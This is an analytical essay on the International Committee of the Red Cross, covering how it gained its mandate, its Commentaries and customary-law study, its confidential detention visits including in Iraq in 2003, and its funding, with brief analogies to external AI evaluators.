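Jessica Green, a political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of private authority in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), a study of environmental rules that helps describe how the Red Cross got its authority. States can delegate authority by giving a private body a task under a treaty. A private body can also act as an entrepreneur, writing its own rules and persuading others to adopt them, as with private standards for organic food and green buildings. The book's chapter "A Theory of Private Authority" treats expertise as a main reason people consent to such rules, because it lets the private body offer them some benefit.

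The self-appointed committee of 1863 was an entrepreneur in this sense. States later delegated some tasks to it, such as visiting prisoners and running the tracing agency. Green likewise found that the tasks states delegate in environmental treaties mostly involve carrying out the treaty. Even with its mandate, the ICRC may only "prepare" new law.

The ICRC's authority was only partly self-made, though. The committee depended on governments from the start because it needed a treaty, whereas an organic food label can succeed with no government involved if enough farmers and shops adopt it.

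### Did the work come before the mandate?

ICRC writers often describe the organisation's mandate as recognition of work it was already doing. There is good evidence for this in the case of prison visits. Measures the ICRC introduced for prisoners in the First World War became law in the Geneva Convention of 1929. According to the ICRC's commentary *Article 126* (2021), the article on visits recognised a supervisory role that the ICRC already played before 1949 on its own initiative.

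These accounts come from the ICRC itself, which has an interest in showing that it earned its mandate. But there is little doubt about the order of events. Wylie and Cameron also challenge the usual view that the modern law of war took shape only after 1945.

The claim is weaker for drafting. The committee had hardly any record of work in war when governments adopted its text in 1864. Much later, states sometimes gave the ICRC a mandate before the work began. In 1995, for example, the International Conference asked it to report on customary law, and the study took almost ten years. The ICRC had been working for more than a century when it received that request, which presumably made states more willing to trust it with a new task.

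Useful work was also not enough to secure a strong mandate. Prisoners in a civil war need visits as badly as prisoners of war do, yet states gave the ICRC a right of access to prisoners of war and only a right to offer its services in civil wars. The difference probably arose because governments wanted protection for their own captured soldiers but did not want outsiders interfering in rebellions at home. Even after 1949, some recognition came slowly. The US State Department refused for years to treat the ICRC as an international organisation, until Congress changed the law and a presidential order applied it in 1988.

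A body can start without a mandate if it offers something the parties already want and cannot get as easily from anyone else. Until it gets a mandate, which may take a long time, it has to rely on the parties' consent. The ICRC was 86 years old when states wrote its right to visit prisoners of war into a treaty. An AI evaluator that tests models at a developer's invitation is in a similar position to the ICRC's delegates before that treaty, because the developer can withdraw the invitation.

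A new body's early habits would also matter more than they seem at first. States tended to write into law what the ICRC was already doing, including its access to camps and its tracing work. If a new body accepts narrow access in its first years in order to be welcome, governments may later write that limit into its mandate.

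## Who decides what the rules mean?

The ICRC has no power to rule on what the law of war means. The ICRC lawyer Melzer (2009) acknowledged in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that only a competent court, or states acting together, can give a binding interpretation. But courts usually rule years after the event, and states seldom agree. A military lawyer who needs an answer before tomorrow's attack will probably look it up, often in something the ICRC wrote.

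The ICRC's Commentaries explain the Geneva Conventions article by article. Its 2005 study puts customary law, which is unwritten, into words. Its 2009 guidance covers only the question of when a civilian who joins the fighting becomes a lawful target. None of these texts binds anyone, and governments have received them very differently.

### The Commentaries

Moynier published the first commentary in 1870, on the Convention he had helped to draft. According to *From the Gilded Age to the Digital Age* (2022), individual jurists who had taken part in the drafting wrote the early commentaries. Commentaries also came from outside the ICRC, such as the one on the law of land warfare that Alfons Waltzog published in Berlin in 1942. A reviewer in the ICRC's journal complained in April 1945 that it mainly reflected German thinking of the time and often strayed from the spirit of the Conventions.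 A government at war has an interest in how its own lawyers read the rules, which is a good reason to want a commentary from someone else.

Pictet edited a four-volume commentary on the 1949 Conventions during the 1950s. The ICRC began to replace it in 2011, according to its *Launch of the Updated Commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention*. New volumes on the first three Conventions came out in 2016, 2017 and 2020. The volume on the Fourth, which protects civilians, followed in 2025 after five years of work, and the 1977 Protocols are next. Outsiders now help edit the series. The committee for the latest volume included a judge from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and the chief legal adviser at New Zealand's joint forces headquarters.

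The ICRC interprets the Geneva Conventions using the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It then considers how states have applied the treaty since, and what other international law applies between them. For example, the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids exposing the people it protects to "public curiosity". The ICRC now reads those words to cover social media as well as the press, so a soldier who posts a humiliating video of a detainee may break a rule that governments wrote in 1949. The ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* also lists readings that it rejects, such as one that would allow an army to agree to let relief through and then demand so much paperwork that nothing arrives.

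The same method can produce readings that governments dispute. In Article 1 of all four Conventions, states promise to "respect and ensure respect" for the rules. This clearly requires a state to control its own forces, but it may or may not require the state to act when another state, perhaps an ally, breaks the rules. In its 2016 and 2017 volumes, the ICRC said without qualification that it does, and many governments objected, including the United States. In 2020 the ICRC kept its reading and called it the prevailing view, but noted that others disagreed.

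Michael Meier, a civilian adviser to the US Army on the law of war, used this episode in *The Updated GCIII Commentary* (2021), a post on West Point's Articles of War blog. He accused the ICRC of presenting what the law should be as what it already is. He also objected that the ICRC had supplied a purpose for the Third Convention without discussing the 1949 vote, in which delegates rejected by a large majority a preamble that would have set one out. He did not dispute the ICRC's wording, which combined humane treatment with keeping captured soldiers off the battlefield.

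In Articles of War's *Interpretation in the Updated GCIII Commentary* (2020), another American critic, Sean Watts, praised the new volume's scholarship but doubted that it would guide government lawyers as reliably as Pictet's had. A member of the volume's editorial committee answered both critics in Articles of War's *Is the Time for Law of War Treaty Commentaries Over?* (2021), pointing out that an earlier academic commentary, to which Watts had contributed, was just as open to Meier's objections. That is a fair defence against the charge of unusual carelessness, but it doesn't help an army lawyer who needs to know which passages governments accept. A note that others disagree with a passage is more useful, and the ICRC says it acknowledges diverging views in the 2025 volume too.

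### Writing down unwritten law

A commentary at least has a treaty to explain, but in 1995 the treaties left gaps. Nearly every state had joined the Geneva Conventions by then, but 54 were still outside Protocol I, which contains many of the rules on how to fight. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law* (1995) described the treaty rules on fighting in civil wars as "very rudimentary and incomplete". Customary law might fill these gaps, but someone would first have to establish what it was.

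In January 1995 a group of government experts recommended that the ICRC prepare a report on customary law, and in December the International Conference gave the ICRC that task. For a rule to be customary law, states must generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents is a general practice but not customary law, because nobody thinks the law requires it.

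The ICRC decided early on not to judge custom by battlefield conduct alone, since that could turn common abuses into law. Its researchers also gathered military manuals, legislation, court judgments and official statements from nearly fifty countries, and its staff searched the ICRC's archives on nearly forty recent conflicts. More than 150 government and academic experts took part. The ICRC had planned to discuss draft reports with experts in 1997, but it didn't publish the study until March 2005, nearly ten years after the request.

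The study contains 161 short rules with commentaries, and a second volume of evidence. Its most important finding is that most of the rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Rule 7, for instance, forbids attacks on civilian property in both, although the treaties on civil wars had not expressly done so. Where the evidence was thinner, the study marks a rule as only "arguably" applicable in civil wars. It also omits parts of Protocol I, including the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, which was left out because of contrary practice by states outside the Protocol.

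### The American objections and the reply

The United States had never joined Protocol I, but if the study was right, many of the Protocol's rules bound it anyway. In November 2006 the top lawyers of the State and Defense Departments wrote to the ICRC's president. *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007) reproduces the letter's contents. The lawyers accepted that many of the rules applied in wars between states, but refused to accept the study's conclusions about custom without further analysis.

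Bellinger and Haynes complained mainly that the evidence of state practice was weak. They thought the study relied too much on military manuals and UN General Assembly resolutions, and too little on what armies did in combat. A government may support a resolution simply to avoid breaking a consensus, or put a rule in its manual as a matter of policy. The United States, for example, applies the rules in its manuals in every kind of war, but does not believe that the law obliges it to do so in civil wars. Bellinger and Haynes also wanted less weight given to statements by the ICRC and non-governmental groups, and more to the practice of states with long experience of war.

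Bellinger and Haynes also found many of the rules too simple. Rule 31 reads, in full, "Humanitarian relief personnel must be respected and protected." Under the treaties, relief workers need the consent of the state where they work and must keep to the terms of their mission. Bellinger and Haynes agreed that soldiers may not attack a relief worker who lacks consent. But a state may require that worker to get consent or leave, and Rule 31 does not mention this.

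In *Customary International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts (2007), one of the study's two main authors, replied that soldiers loot and attack civilians in many wars, yet nobody concludes that the law allows it. To tell a precedent from a violation, a lawyer has to look at what governments say about an act as well as the act itself. Henckaerts also thought that one manual could represent many precedents, since it records what an army trains its soldiers to do. Some practice is hard to count at all, since every day that armies refrain from using blinding lasers supports the ban on them.

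The reply is convincing on the non-governmental groups. The volume of evidence puts their statements under a heading for material that the authors gave no weight, and the commentaries on the rules never rely on them. ICRC statements counted as practice, though Henckaerts wrote that they were never decisive. He rejected giving extra weight to experienced military powers. That idea came from the law of the sea, and while only some states have a coast, any state may find itself at war.

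Henckaerts was less convincing on *opinio juris*. The Americans had complained that the authors simply inferred legal belief from practice. He answered that the authors had analysed belief for every rule, but had usually not set out that analysis in the commentaries. Readers can check the manuals and judgments themselves, but they mostly have to trust the authors' analysis of belief.

Henckaerts also conceded that the first printing had accidentally left out a note explaining that only the 161 rules, not their commentaries, stated customary law. He accepted that Rule 45, on severe environmental damage, had not become custom for nuclear weapons. But he defended leaving a consent requirement out of Rule 31. The commentary discusses consent, and because the rule covers civil wars, requiring it from "the parties" would have given rebels a say over relief work too.

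Part of the dispute was about what custom is. Erakat (2013), in *The U.S. v. the Red Cross*, contrasts a traditional approach, which looks mainly at what states do, with a modern one that gives more weight to what they say together. Erakat prefers the modern approach for the law of war, but finds the ICRC's case for Rule 157, which lets any state try war crimes committed anywhere, arguably wrong even by that standard. So the American lawyers may have been right about that rule even if their general method was too strict. In 2021 Meier repeated their complaint about too much reliance on manuals and on the ICRC's own statements, this time in the Commentary.

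### How courts and armies came to use the study

Bellinger and Haynes promised further comments, but the US government never published a fuller review. No close ally responded as harshly. A British Foreign Office lawyer had said in 2005 that the rules described too much of what states should do and too little of what they did. Yet at the public inquiry into the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi in British custody, the Ministry of Defence's lawyers accepted eleven of the rules as customary law, using the study as their main authority.

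Milanovic and Sivakumaran tried to measure how widespread this acceptance was. They searched the judgments that fourteen international courts and tribunals issued between the study's publication in 2005 and 31 July 2021. They also looked at domestic judgments, military manuals and UN documents. For each citation of the study, they noted whether the judges or officials agreed with it, cited any other authority, or examined the evidence themselves.

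They found citations of the study in at least 50 international judgments, as well as 18 separate opinions and one arbitral award. Only two of the 162 citations expressed disagreement. In one, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further than the ICRC and held that the presumption of civilian status did apply in civil wars. In 99 citations, the judges relied on the study without investigating whether the rule was customary. Judges made some assessment of their own in only nine, and it was usually cursory.

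The European Court of Human Rights became more deferential to the ICRC's study over time. In 2008 its judges wrote that the study "proposes" a rule. By 2015 they cited the study's Rule 132 as their only authority for a customary right of displaced people to return home. In 2017 they quoted several of the study's rules much as they would quote legislation.

Some armies rely on the study heavily too. New Zealand's military manual contains about 242 references to it, and Denmark's about 227. Both manuals include cautions, and Denmark's warns that a reference does not necessarily mean that the manual reflects Denmark's obligations. The US Defense Department's manual cites the study once, at the very end, to repeat the American criticisms.

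These figures probably leave out many uses of the study, because outsiders cannot see government lawyers' confidential advice. They may also overstate its influence. Milanovic and Sivakumaran found at least 141 domestic judgments that cited it, but 78 were Colombian and 26 came from one court in Bosnia. A single Colombian judge's separate opinions accounted for 38. Most international citations were routine and did not decide the case. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, did not cite the study in any judgment in the period, although one of its judges did so in three separate opinions. Frequent citation of undisputed rules is weak evidence that the ICRC can settle a contested one.

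Still, Milanovic and Sivakumaran argue that even routine citations build authority. Their example is common Article 3, which the International Court of Justice declared customary law in 1986 without showing any evidence or citing anyone. The Yugoslavia tribunal then cited that court, the Rwanda tribunal cited the Yugoslavia tribunal, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone cited both tribunals. Convenience also adds to the Red Cross study's authority, because few courts have the time, language skills and documents to prove a custom from scratch, and nobody has produced a rival study.

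Governments could have stopped this process. The two lawyers conclude that the study is "exactly as authoritative as States have allowed it to be". They think a joint rejection by governments in 2005 would have ended the study's authority at once, and that a sustained campaign by several powerful states could still disrupt it. Opposition from one government, even the United States, was not enough.

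That may give states too much credit, since silence does not always mean agreement. Repetition can also spread a mistake as easily as a sound rule. If Erakat is right about Rule 157, further citations would make the rule harder to challenge without improving the evidence for it.

### When may soldiers attack a civilian?

The ICRC had more trouble with the narrower question of when civilians lose their protection from attack. The law protects them "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but no treaty defines "a direct part". A civilian who shoots at soldiers clearly takes a direct part, and a baker who sells them bread does not. Private contractors, and farmers who plant bombs at night, are harder to classify.

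From 2003 to 2008 the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a Dutch legal research centre, held five expert meetings on the problem. At each one, 40 to 50 lawyers from armies, governments, universities and non-governmental groups took part in a private capacity. Melzer then wrote the guidance, and the ICRC's Assembly adopted it in February 2009.

Under the guidance, an act must pass three tests to count as direct participation:

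- It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
- The act, or the military operation of which it forms an integral part, must cause that harm directly.
- Its specific purpose must be to help one side by harming the other.

A civilian who passes all three tests loses protection while preparing for the act, carrying it out, and travelling there and back, and regains it afterwards. Under the guidance, members of an organised armed group whose lasting role is to fight have a "continuous combat function", and soldiers may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep. A person who only cooks for the group remains a civilian.

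The experts did not agree on all of this. In 2007, 26 of them sent written comments on a draft, and the ICRC (2008) wrote a paper on the remaining disputes for the last meeting. The plan had been to produce a consensus document. Instead, according to Michael Schmitt, an American legal scholar who wrote one of the project's background papers, a significant number of participants, including him, asked the ICRC to remove their names because they feared readers would think they supported the guidance. The ICRC published it without naming any participants and stated in the foreword that the views were its alone.

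Schmitt objected to the rule that an armed group counts as an armed force only if it belongs to a party to the conflict. He thought it should also matter whom the group is fighting. An independent militia that fires on soldiers is their enemy even if it fights on nobody's behalf, yet under the guidance the militia's members would keep the greater protection given to civilians.

The fiercest criticism concerned a limit on force. Melzer wrote that soldiers may use no more force against a lawful target than they need for a legitimate military purpose, so if they could safely capture a fighter, they might have no right to kill. Schmitt thought this had nothing to do with deciding who was taking a direct part in hostilities. He called the guidance valuable, but argued that it repeatedly favoured humanity over military necessity and that states would therefore be sceptical of it. Krebsbach's *Totality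 of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach with the US Defense Department's own, set out in its manual.

### Why did the study do better?

Milanovic and Sivakumaran did not count citations to the guidance, so the comparison rests mostly on how governments and experts received the two texts. States had asked for the study, which gave it an advantage. The ICRC started the work on direct participation on its own initiative, under its general mandate to clarify the law. The request probably helped most in the first few years, when the study was most vulnerable. It explains less of the later success, since courts that cite the study hardly ever mention the request.

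The evidence probably mattered more. For many of the 161 rules, the ICRC could cite a large body of manuals, laws and official statements. On direct participation, it had examples from practice but no agreed definition, so it had to choose between readings that serious military lawyers were ready to dispute. An interpreter of AI safety norms would often face the same difficulty, because little settled practice shows when a developer has "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

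Governments could also more easily accept only part of the study. The British Ministry of Defence could endorse eleven rules while still doubting others. Melzer, by contrast, wrote that his ten recommendations made proper sense only as a whole, so a government that disliked the limit on force had a reason to distrust the others.

The stakes were also much higher for the guidance than for the study. A judge can cite the study for an uncontroversial point at almost no risk. The guidance affects whom soldiers may shoot, and a defence ministry is unlikely to accept the ICRC's view on that if it thinks doing so will get its own troops killed.

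Critics could then use the consultation itself against the guidance. The ICRC had invited experts partly to make the guidance more persuasive, so their withdrawal did more damage than criticism from people who had never taken part. Melzer's footnotes directed readers to records of the main disagreements, but the dissenters still withdrew their names. The ICRC handled the later dispute over Article 1 with less damage by keeping its own view in the 2020 Commentary and stating openly that others disagreed.

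## How does the Red Cross monitor conduct in war?

The ICRC sends delegates into prisons to check whether an army treats its prisoners lawfully. They talk to prisoners alone, tell the people in charge what they found, and return to see what has changed. The ICRC also addresses violations in the fighting, but a delegate can inspect a prison far more easily than a battle. In 2003 its delegates visited 469,648 detainees in 1,923 places of detention, according to a press briefing, *Iraq* (ICRC, 2004). The ICRC keeps almost all of its delegates' findings confidential.

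### A detention visit

The ICRC sets the same four conditions for visiting detainees in every country, which it listed in a report on Iraq that later leaked (ICRC, 2004). Delegates must have access to all detainees within its mandate, where they are held. They must be able to speak privately with any detainee they choose and record that person's identity. The detaining authority must let them repeat the visit, and it must tell the ICRC about arrests, transfers and releases.

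Without these conditions, an authority could easily mislead delegates by showing them only its healthiest prisoners or posting a guard within earshot. Recording names also makes it harder for the authority to make a prisoner disappear, because delegates can ask to see that person on their next visit. Repeat visits give some protection to people who complain, though not always enough. One man in Iraq said that his interrogators beat him more after he told them he would complain to the ICRC.

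Delegates begin a visit by talking with the prison's officers, who explain how many people they hold and who has arrived, left, died or gone to hospital. The officers then show them round the premises. Next, the delegates interview prisoners in private, with no time limit and wherever the delegates choose. A medical delegate may examine prisoners to see whether their injuries match their accounts. At the end, the delegates give the officers their findings and recommendations. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that the ICRC's director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, said the delegates usually put these in writing too.

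A confidential Red Cross report can go to officials other than the prison commander. In December 2003 the ICRC sent the State Department a paper on its fifth visit to the American prison at Guantánamo Bay (ICRC, 2003). According to the cover letter, the original went to the commander there, with copies to the regional command, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. One recipient was John Bellinger, who later co-signed the American objections to the customary law study.

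Recipients don't have to act on the ICRC's recommendations. The Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations, which the US defence secretary appointed in 2004, explained that a commander might reject a recommendation because he lacked resources or read the law differently. The Pentagon had no policy of replying in writing, and the ICRC did not expect written replies. Delegates therefore have to find out on their next visit whether anything has changed. If nothing has, the ICRC may take the problem to a higher level.

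### When private talks fail

The ICRC has published its rules for responding to violations, most recently in *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations* (2005). It stays silent in public on the condition that the authority concerned commits to taking its recommendations into account. If private talks don't work, the ICRC may quietly ask another government, or anyone else with influence, to press the authority. It does this only if it trusts them to keep the information confidential.

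The ICRC may also say publicly that the talks are going badly, without describing the violations in detail. The reason for speaking publicly, according to the guidelines, is that people may mistake its silence for approval.

The last step is public condemnation, in which the ICRC states that a party's acts break the law. It requires all four of these conditions:

- The violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated.
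- Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources establish them.
- Confidential talks, and any attempt to enlist others, have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for judgement. The ICRC has to consider the victims' long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, and it can nearly always justify silence by arguing that they will need its visits later. The guidelines favour speaking publicly in one situation, when delegates witness something particularly serious that the public does not know about. A later policy (ICRC, 2013) also allows the ICRC, in exceptional cases, to denounce major violations even with no hope of a tangible result.

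Outsiders can't easily check how the ICRC applies these conditions, because the third depends on private talks. The ICRC keeps its general files closed for 40 years and files with personal information for 60. Its best-known decision to stay silent was about Nazi persecution in 1942, and historians have had to judge that decision long after anyone could change it.

### What the ICRC told the coalition in Iraq

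The leaked report is a rare record of the method in use during a war. It summarises what the ICRC learned from some 29 visits to 14 places of detention between March and November 2003, and what the ICRC told the American-led coalition during that period.

| Date in 2003 | What the ICRC did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Told the British commander's political adviser about ill-treatment during interrogation at Umm Qasr | Interrogators there stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs |
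| May | Sent a memorandum based on over 200 allegations of ill-treatment during capture and interrogation | The coalition removed wristbands that marked foreign detainees as "terrorist" |
| Early July | Sent a paper on about 50 allegations against military intelligence at Camp Cropper, at Baghdad's airport | The coalition closed the section, and ill-treatment of that group fell sharply or stopped |
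| August | Complained at the highest level that families were not learning of arrests | Some improvement, though hundreds of families still waited weeks or months for news |
| Mid-October | Interrupted its visits to the interrogation cells at Abu Ghraib and asked for an explanation | The officer in charge of interrogation said the treatment was "part of the process" |

At Abu Ghraib, the delegates saw prisoners held naked in empty, completely dark concrete cells, allegedly for days. Prisoners could earn clothes, bedding or a light by cooperating. The medical delegate found people with memory problems, incoherent speech and suicidal tendencies, and one who did not respond to pain.

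The ICRC complained in writing, and the US Army replied on 24 December. A senior officer later said the Army had used its reply to tell the ICRC not to seek unannounced inspections of the cellblock. Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, whose brigade guarded the prison, signed the reply but said Army lawyers had drafted most of it. She said in *Officer Says Army Tried to Curb Red Cross Visits to Prison in Iraq* that senior officers in Baghdad had treated the ICRC's complaint in "a light-hearted manner".

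In February 2004 the ICRC gave its summary report to Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, and General Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander. By 5 March two State Department officials, Santos and Cassidy (2004), were emailing it to others. The report became public only on 7 May, when the *Wall Street Journal* printed long extracts, days after photographs of the abuse at Abu Ghraib had caused an international scandal. The ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, was "profoundly disturbed" by the leak, according to an ICRC news release (2004).

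The evidence that the private warnings worked comes almost entirely from the ICRC, and the coalition may have had other reasons for some of the changes. But two of the changes came soon after a complaint about a particular place, which makes the ICRC's account plausible. The improvements did not spread to other prisons. At Umm Qasr, brutal treatment reportedly stopped when the American 800th Military Police Brigade took over as guards, but soldiers from the same brigade later guarded Abu Ghraib.

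Krähenbühl explained that the ICRC faced "a broader pattern and a system, as opposed to individual acts". The American generals Jones and Fay put more blame on individuals. Their *Investigation of Intelligence Activities At Abu Ghraib* named misconduct by a small group of "morally corrupt" soldiers and civilians as a primary cause of the abuse, along with indiscipline and failures of leadership. Krähenbühl and the generals were partly describing different conduct. Soldiers knew that the sexual and violent abuse was forbidden, but Jones accepted that some may honestly have thought their superiors condoned practices such as removing clothes. As far as one can tell, the officer who told the ICRC that keeping prisoners naked in dark cells was part of the process wasn't hiding a crime from his superiors.

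A complaint to a local commander can stop guards who are breaking orders. It is much less likely to work if the commander thinks the treatment is allowed, in which case the ICRC has to persuade someone higher up. Jones found senior officers responsible for failing to respond to the ICRC's reports in time. The Independent Panel urged commanders to use those reports as an early warning of abuse, but complained that the ICRC's reading of the law would rule out interrogation operations altogether. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what the rules meant, and more visits could not resolve it.

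The coalition also broke the first condition of a visit. According to Human Rights Watch (2004), US Army investigators told Congress that between two dozen and 100 prisoners at Abu Ghraib were hidden from the ICRC at the request of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said publicly that he had ordered one prisoner to be held in secret at the CIA director's request. When prisoners are hidden, delegates can interview everyone on the list and still miss the people most at risk.

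The ICRC was already using four conditions to decide whether to speak out, and by October 2003 the first two were clearly met, since its own delegates had seen repeated and serious ill-treatment. The ICRC said it kept quiet because American officials were making progress, according to a report on the Fox News site. That was a reasonable view after Umm Qasr and Camp Cropper, but it is harder to defend after the reply of 24 December. The Pentagon decided to investigate only when a low-ranking soldier came forward in January.

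### The interpreter who could not testify

The ICRC did not choose to publish the Iraq report, and it also tries to keep such information out of court. In 1999 a former ICRC interpreter wanted to testify at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. He had visited places of detention in the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac with ICRC delegates, and prosecutors thought he could help prove the guilt of some of the men on trial, including Blagoje Simić. The ICRC objected that he had signed a pledge of discretion and that his evidence belonged to the organisation.

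The tribunal (ICTY, 1999) refused to hear him. Two of the three judges reasoned that states had given the ICRC a job under the Geneva Conventions and must therefore have accepted what it needs to do that job, including that its staff not become witnesses. They concluded that states had a treaty obligation to protect the ICRC's information from disclosure in court, and they found the same protection in customary law. They thought the protection was absolute, so it applied however important the evidence might be to the trial.

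The practical reason is that a prison commander would have an incentive to keep delegates out if their notes could be used at his trial. The incentive would be strongest for commanders with the most to hide, whose prisoners most need visits.

The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that the interpreter should not testify, because his evidence was not essential to the prosecution. But in a separate opinion to the ICTY decision, he doubted that the protection was absolute. If only an ICRC employee could prove that an accused man was innocent, Hunt did not accept that a court must convict the man to protect the ICRC's access, or that the man's liberty should depend on the ICRC's own decision. He would have let judges weigh the two interests, though he expected them to favor the ICRC nearly every time.

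Hunt also thought the majority's legal reasoning was too hasty. States had agreed that ICRC staff need not testify in national courts, but in 1949 they could hardly have been thinking of international criminal courts that did not exist until the 1990s. The ICRC had itself let three delegates answer defence questions in writing at Nuremberg in 1946, although their answers apparently contained nothing against the accused.

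States then settled the matter for the International Criminal Court, largely in the ICRC's favour. More than 100 states helped to negotiate the court's Rule 73, which is reproduced in a memorandum by the ICRC (2016). Under this rule, the court must consult the ICRC if ICRC information is of great importance to a case, but it cannot use the information if the ICRC objects in writing. Prosecutors may still use the ICRC's public statements, or get the same facts from someone else, such as a former prisoner. No other organisation received this privilege. The Yugoslavia tribunal had also stressed that the ICRC's role was unique, so evaluators inside AI companies could not simply claim the same protection.

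### Does access depend on silence?

The argument for confidentiality is that the ICRC can help prisoners only if it can reach them, which requires the authorities' trust, and they will trust it only if it keeps quiet about what it sees. On this view, access helps more people than publicity would, so the ICRC should keep quiet unless its private efforts have clearly failed.

Access almost certainly depends on trust. The Third Geneva Convention gives delegates a right to visit prisoners of war, but Hunt noted that in practice they can do so only if the warring parties are willing to let them in. American conduct in Iraq supports his point, since the United States hid prisoners there despite being bound by the Conventions. Trust also protects the delegates, who move around war zones without armed guards.

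The claim that trust depends on silence is much less certain. In the Simić case, the ICRC admitted that nobody could fully verify it, because the ICRC had not been giving evidence in court. It relied instead on the judgement of experienced people, including one of its own senior officials and nine prominent outsiders. General Sir Rupert Smith, a British officer, described how the ICRC agreed with the Bosnian Serbs to evacuate civilians from Zepa in 1995. He thought the civilians would most likely have died without the ICRC. His example is good evidence for neutrality, but it doesn't show whether neutrality or silence persuaded the Bosnian Serbs.

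The prosecutors pointed out that the ICRC sometimes criticises governments in public. The judges were not persuaded, because those statements are general and never accuse named individuals. This suggests a narrower premise, that an authority may tolerate public criticism of its conduct but not visitors who might help convict its officers.

The 2004 leak was an accidental test of the broader version. Newspaper readers around the world learned what the ICRC had found, and three months later the Independent Panel still saw value in the Pentagon's relationship with it. But the ICRC had not leaked the report and had protested loudly about the leak, so the Americans had no reason to feel betrayed. An elected government also has to worry about how shutting the ICRC out during a scandal would look. A military junta or a rebel commander might react differently.

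Whether private access or publicity does more for prisoners depends on the government holding them. In Iraq, the Red Cross's private complaints ended some practices in some places over months, while the Abu Ghraib photographs forced the American government to explain itself within days. By August 2004, official reviews of detention had produced over 300 recommendations, although some of that work had begun before the scandal. Publicity worked because the United States had a free press and a Congress that could question generals. Where a government can ignore both, continued visits by Red Cross delegates probably help prisoners more than publicity does.

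The ICRC can also argue that others will speak if it doesn't. Human Rights Watch can denounce secret detention but usually cannot visit the cells, and prisoners are better off if some organisations denounce abuses and others visit. This is a good defence of silence about abuses that are already public, but it is weak for October 2003, when the delegates had seen inside cells that campaigners and journalists had not.

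On balance, the argument justifies starting in private. It gives much less support to staying private as long as the authorities show some progress, because they can offer small improvements and leave the worst practices alone.

### Could states monitor each other in public?

The Geneva Conventions and the first 1977 Protocol contain other means of checking conduct, but states have hardly used them. The last reported use of a neutral Protecting Power was in the 1980s. Treaties have provided for a formal enquiry into alleged violations since 1929, but none had started by 2015. A fact-finding commission created in 1991 had not had a case by then either. The ICRC and Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015) attributes this to the design of the mechanisms. They cover only wars between states, and generally depend on the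 warring governments agreeing to an investigation or one of them requesting it. The Conventions also do not provide for regular meetings at which other states could ask why nothing has happened.

In 2011 the International Conference asked the ICRC to look for a better way to monitor compliance with the laws of war. The ICRC and Switzerland held nine meetings between July 2012 and April 2015, and more than 140 states took part. An early list of options included country visits, urgent appeals, early warning and the examination of complaints. States gave priority to three milder options: national reports, discussions of general themes, and fact-finding. The final proposal was for a regular Meeting of States built around the reports and discussions. Governments would report on their own compliance, participation would be voluntary, and there would be no new treaty. The ICRC would continue its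 private work as before.

Some governments opposed even this. On 2 December 2015, six days before the International Conference opened, Russia submitted a rival draft resolution on behalf of nine states. Pejic (2016), in *Strengthening compliance with IHL*, names the others as Belarus, Cuba, India, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria, Tajikistan and Venezuela. The Conference could not reach consensus on either draft and agreed only to keep talking.

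The wording of that compromise reflects states' objections. Throughout the consultations, states had worried that governments would use the meeting to attack rivals, that it would duplicate other bodies, and that it would cost too much. They had also disagreed about how to set it up. The new resolution kept the earlier principles and tightened them. States should discuss compliance only within "their own sphere of competence and responsibility", which would make it hard for one government to question another about its conduct. The process also had to be "non-contextualized", which appears to mean it should avoid discussing particular wars.

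The fear of politics had some basis, because a forum of governments could easily turn into a place where each accuses its enemies and defends its allies. The ICRC avoids public controversy for much the same reason. But a meeting on the laws of war would have been of limited use for monitoring if it could not discuss specific wars.

Pejic, a legal adviser at the ICRC, notes that the Conference could have adopted the original proposal by a simple majority. But it normally works by consensus, and the organisers presumably did not want a forum on universal rules to begin with a split. Consensus let a small group of states block a voluntary meeting that the others could have held without them. ICRC president Peter Maurer called the result "disappointing" in the ICRC's *No agreement by States on mechanism to strengthen compliance with rules of war*, and said the proposal had addressed all the concerns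 states had raised.

The follow-up talks used the same rule and added that nothing was agreed until everything was. The ICRC and Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Factual Report on the Proceedings of the Intergovernmental Process on Strengthening Respect* (2019) records six formal meetings. Attendance peaked at 120 delegations in December 2017. A year later, governments could not agree which proposals to pursue, so they asked the organisers for a factual account instead. In March 2019, 81 delegations met in Geneva to take note of that account and close the process. The organisers concluded that "the time was not ripe" for an agreement.

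## How independent is the Red Cross?

The governments that refused to discuss one another's conduct in war also pay for most of the ICRC's work, including its private criticism of them. The members of its Assembly are all Swiss citizens. The National Societies, its partners in most places, work alongside their own governments. These ties give governments opportunities to influence the ICRC and the rest of the Movement, but they don't show that any government has done so. Showing that would require an example of a decision that the ICRC or the rest of the Movement would have made differently without the tie.

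### Who pays?

The ICRC received 1.76 billion Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025, almost 15% less than in 2024. The figures below come from the ICRC's *Annual Report 2025 Overview*.

| Donors in 2025 | Amount in CHF | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | Over 1.47 billion | 84% |
| Private and public sources | Over 229 million | 13% |
| International institutions | Almost 27 million | 2% |
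| National Societies | 24 million | 1% |

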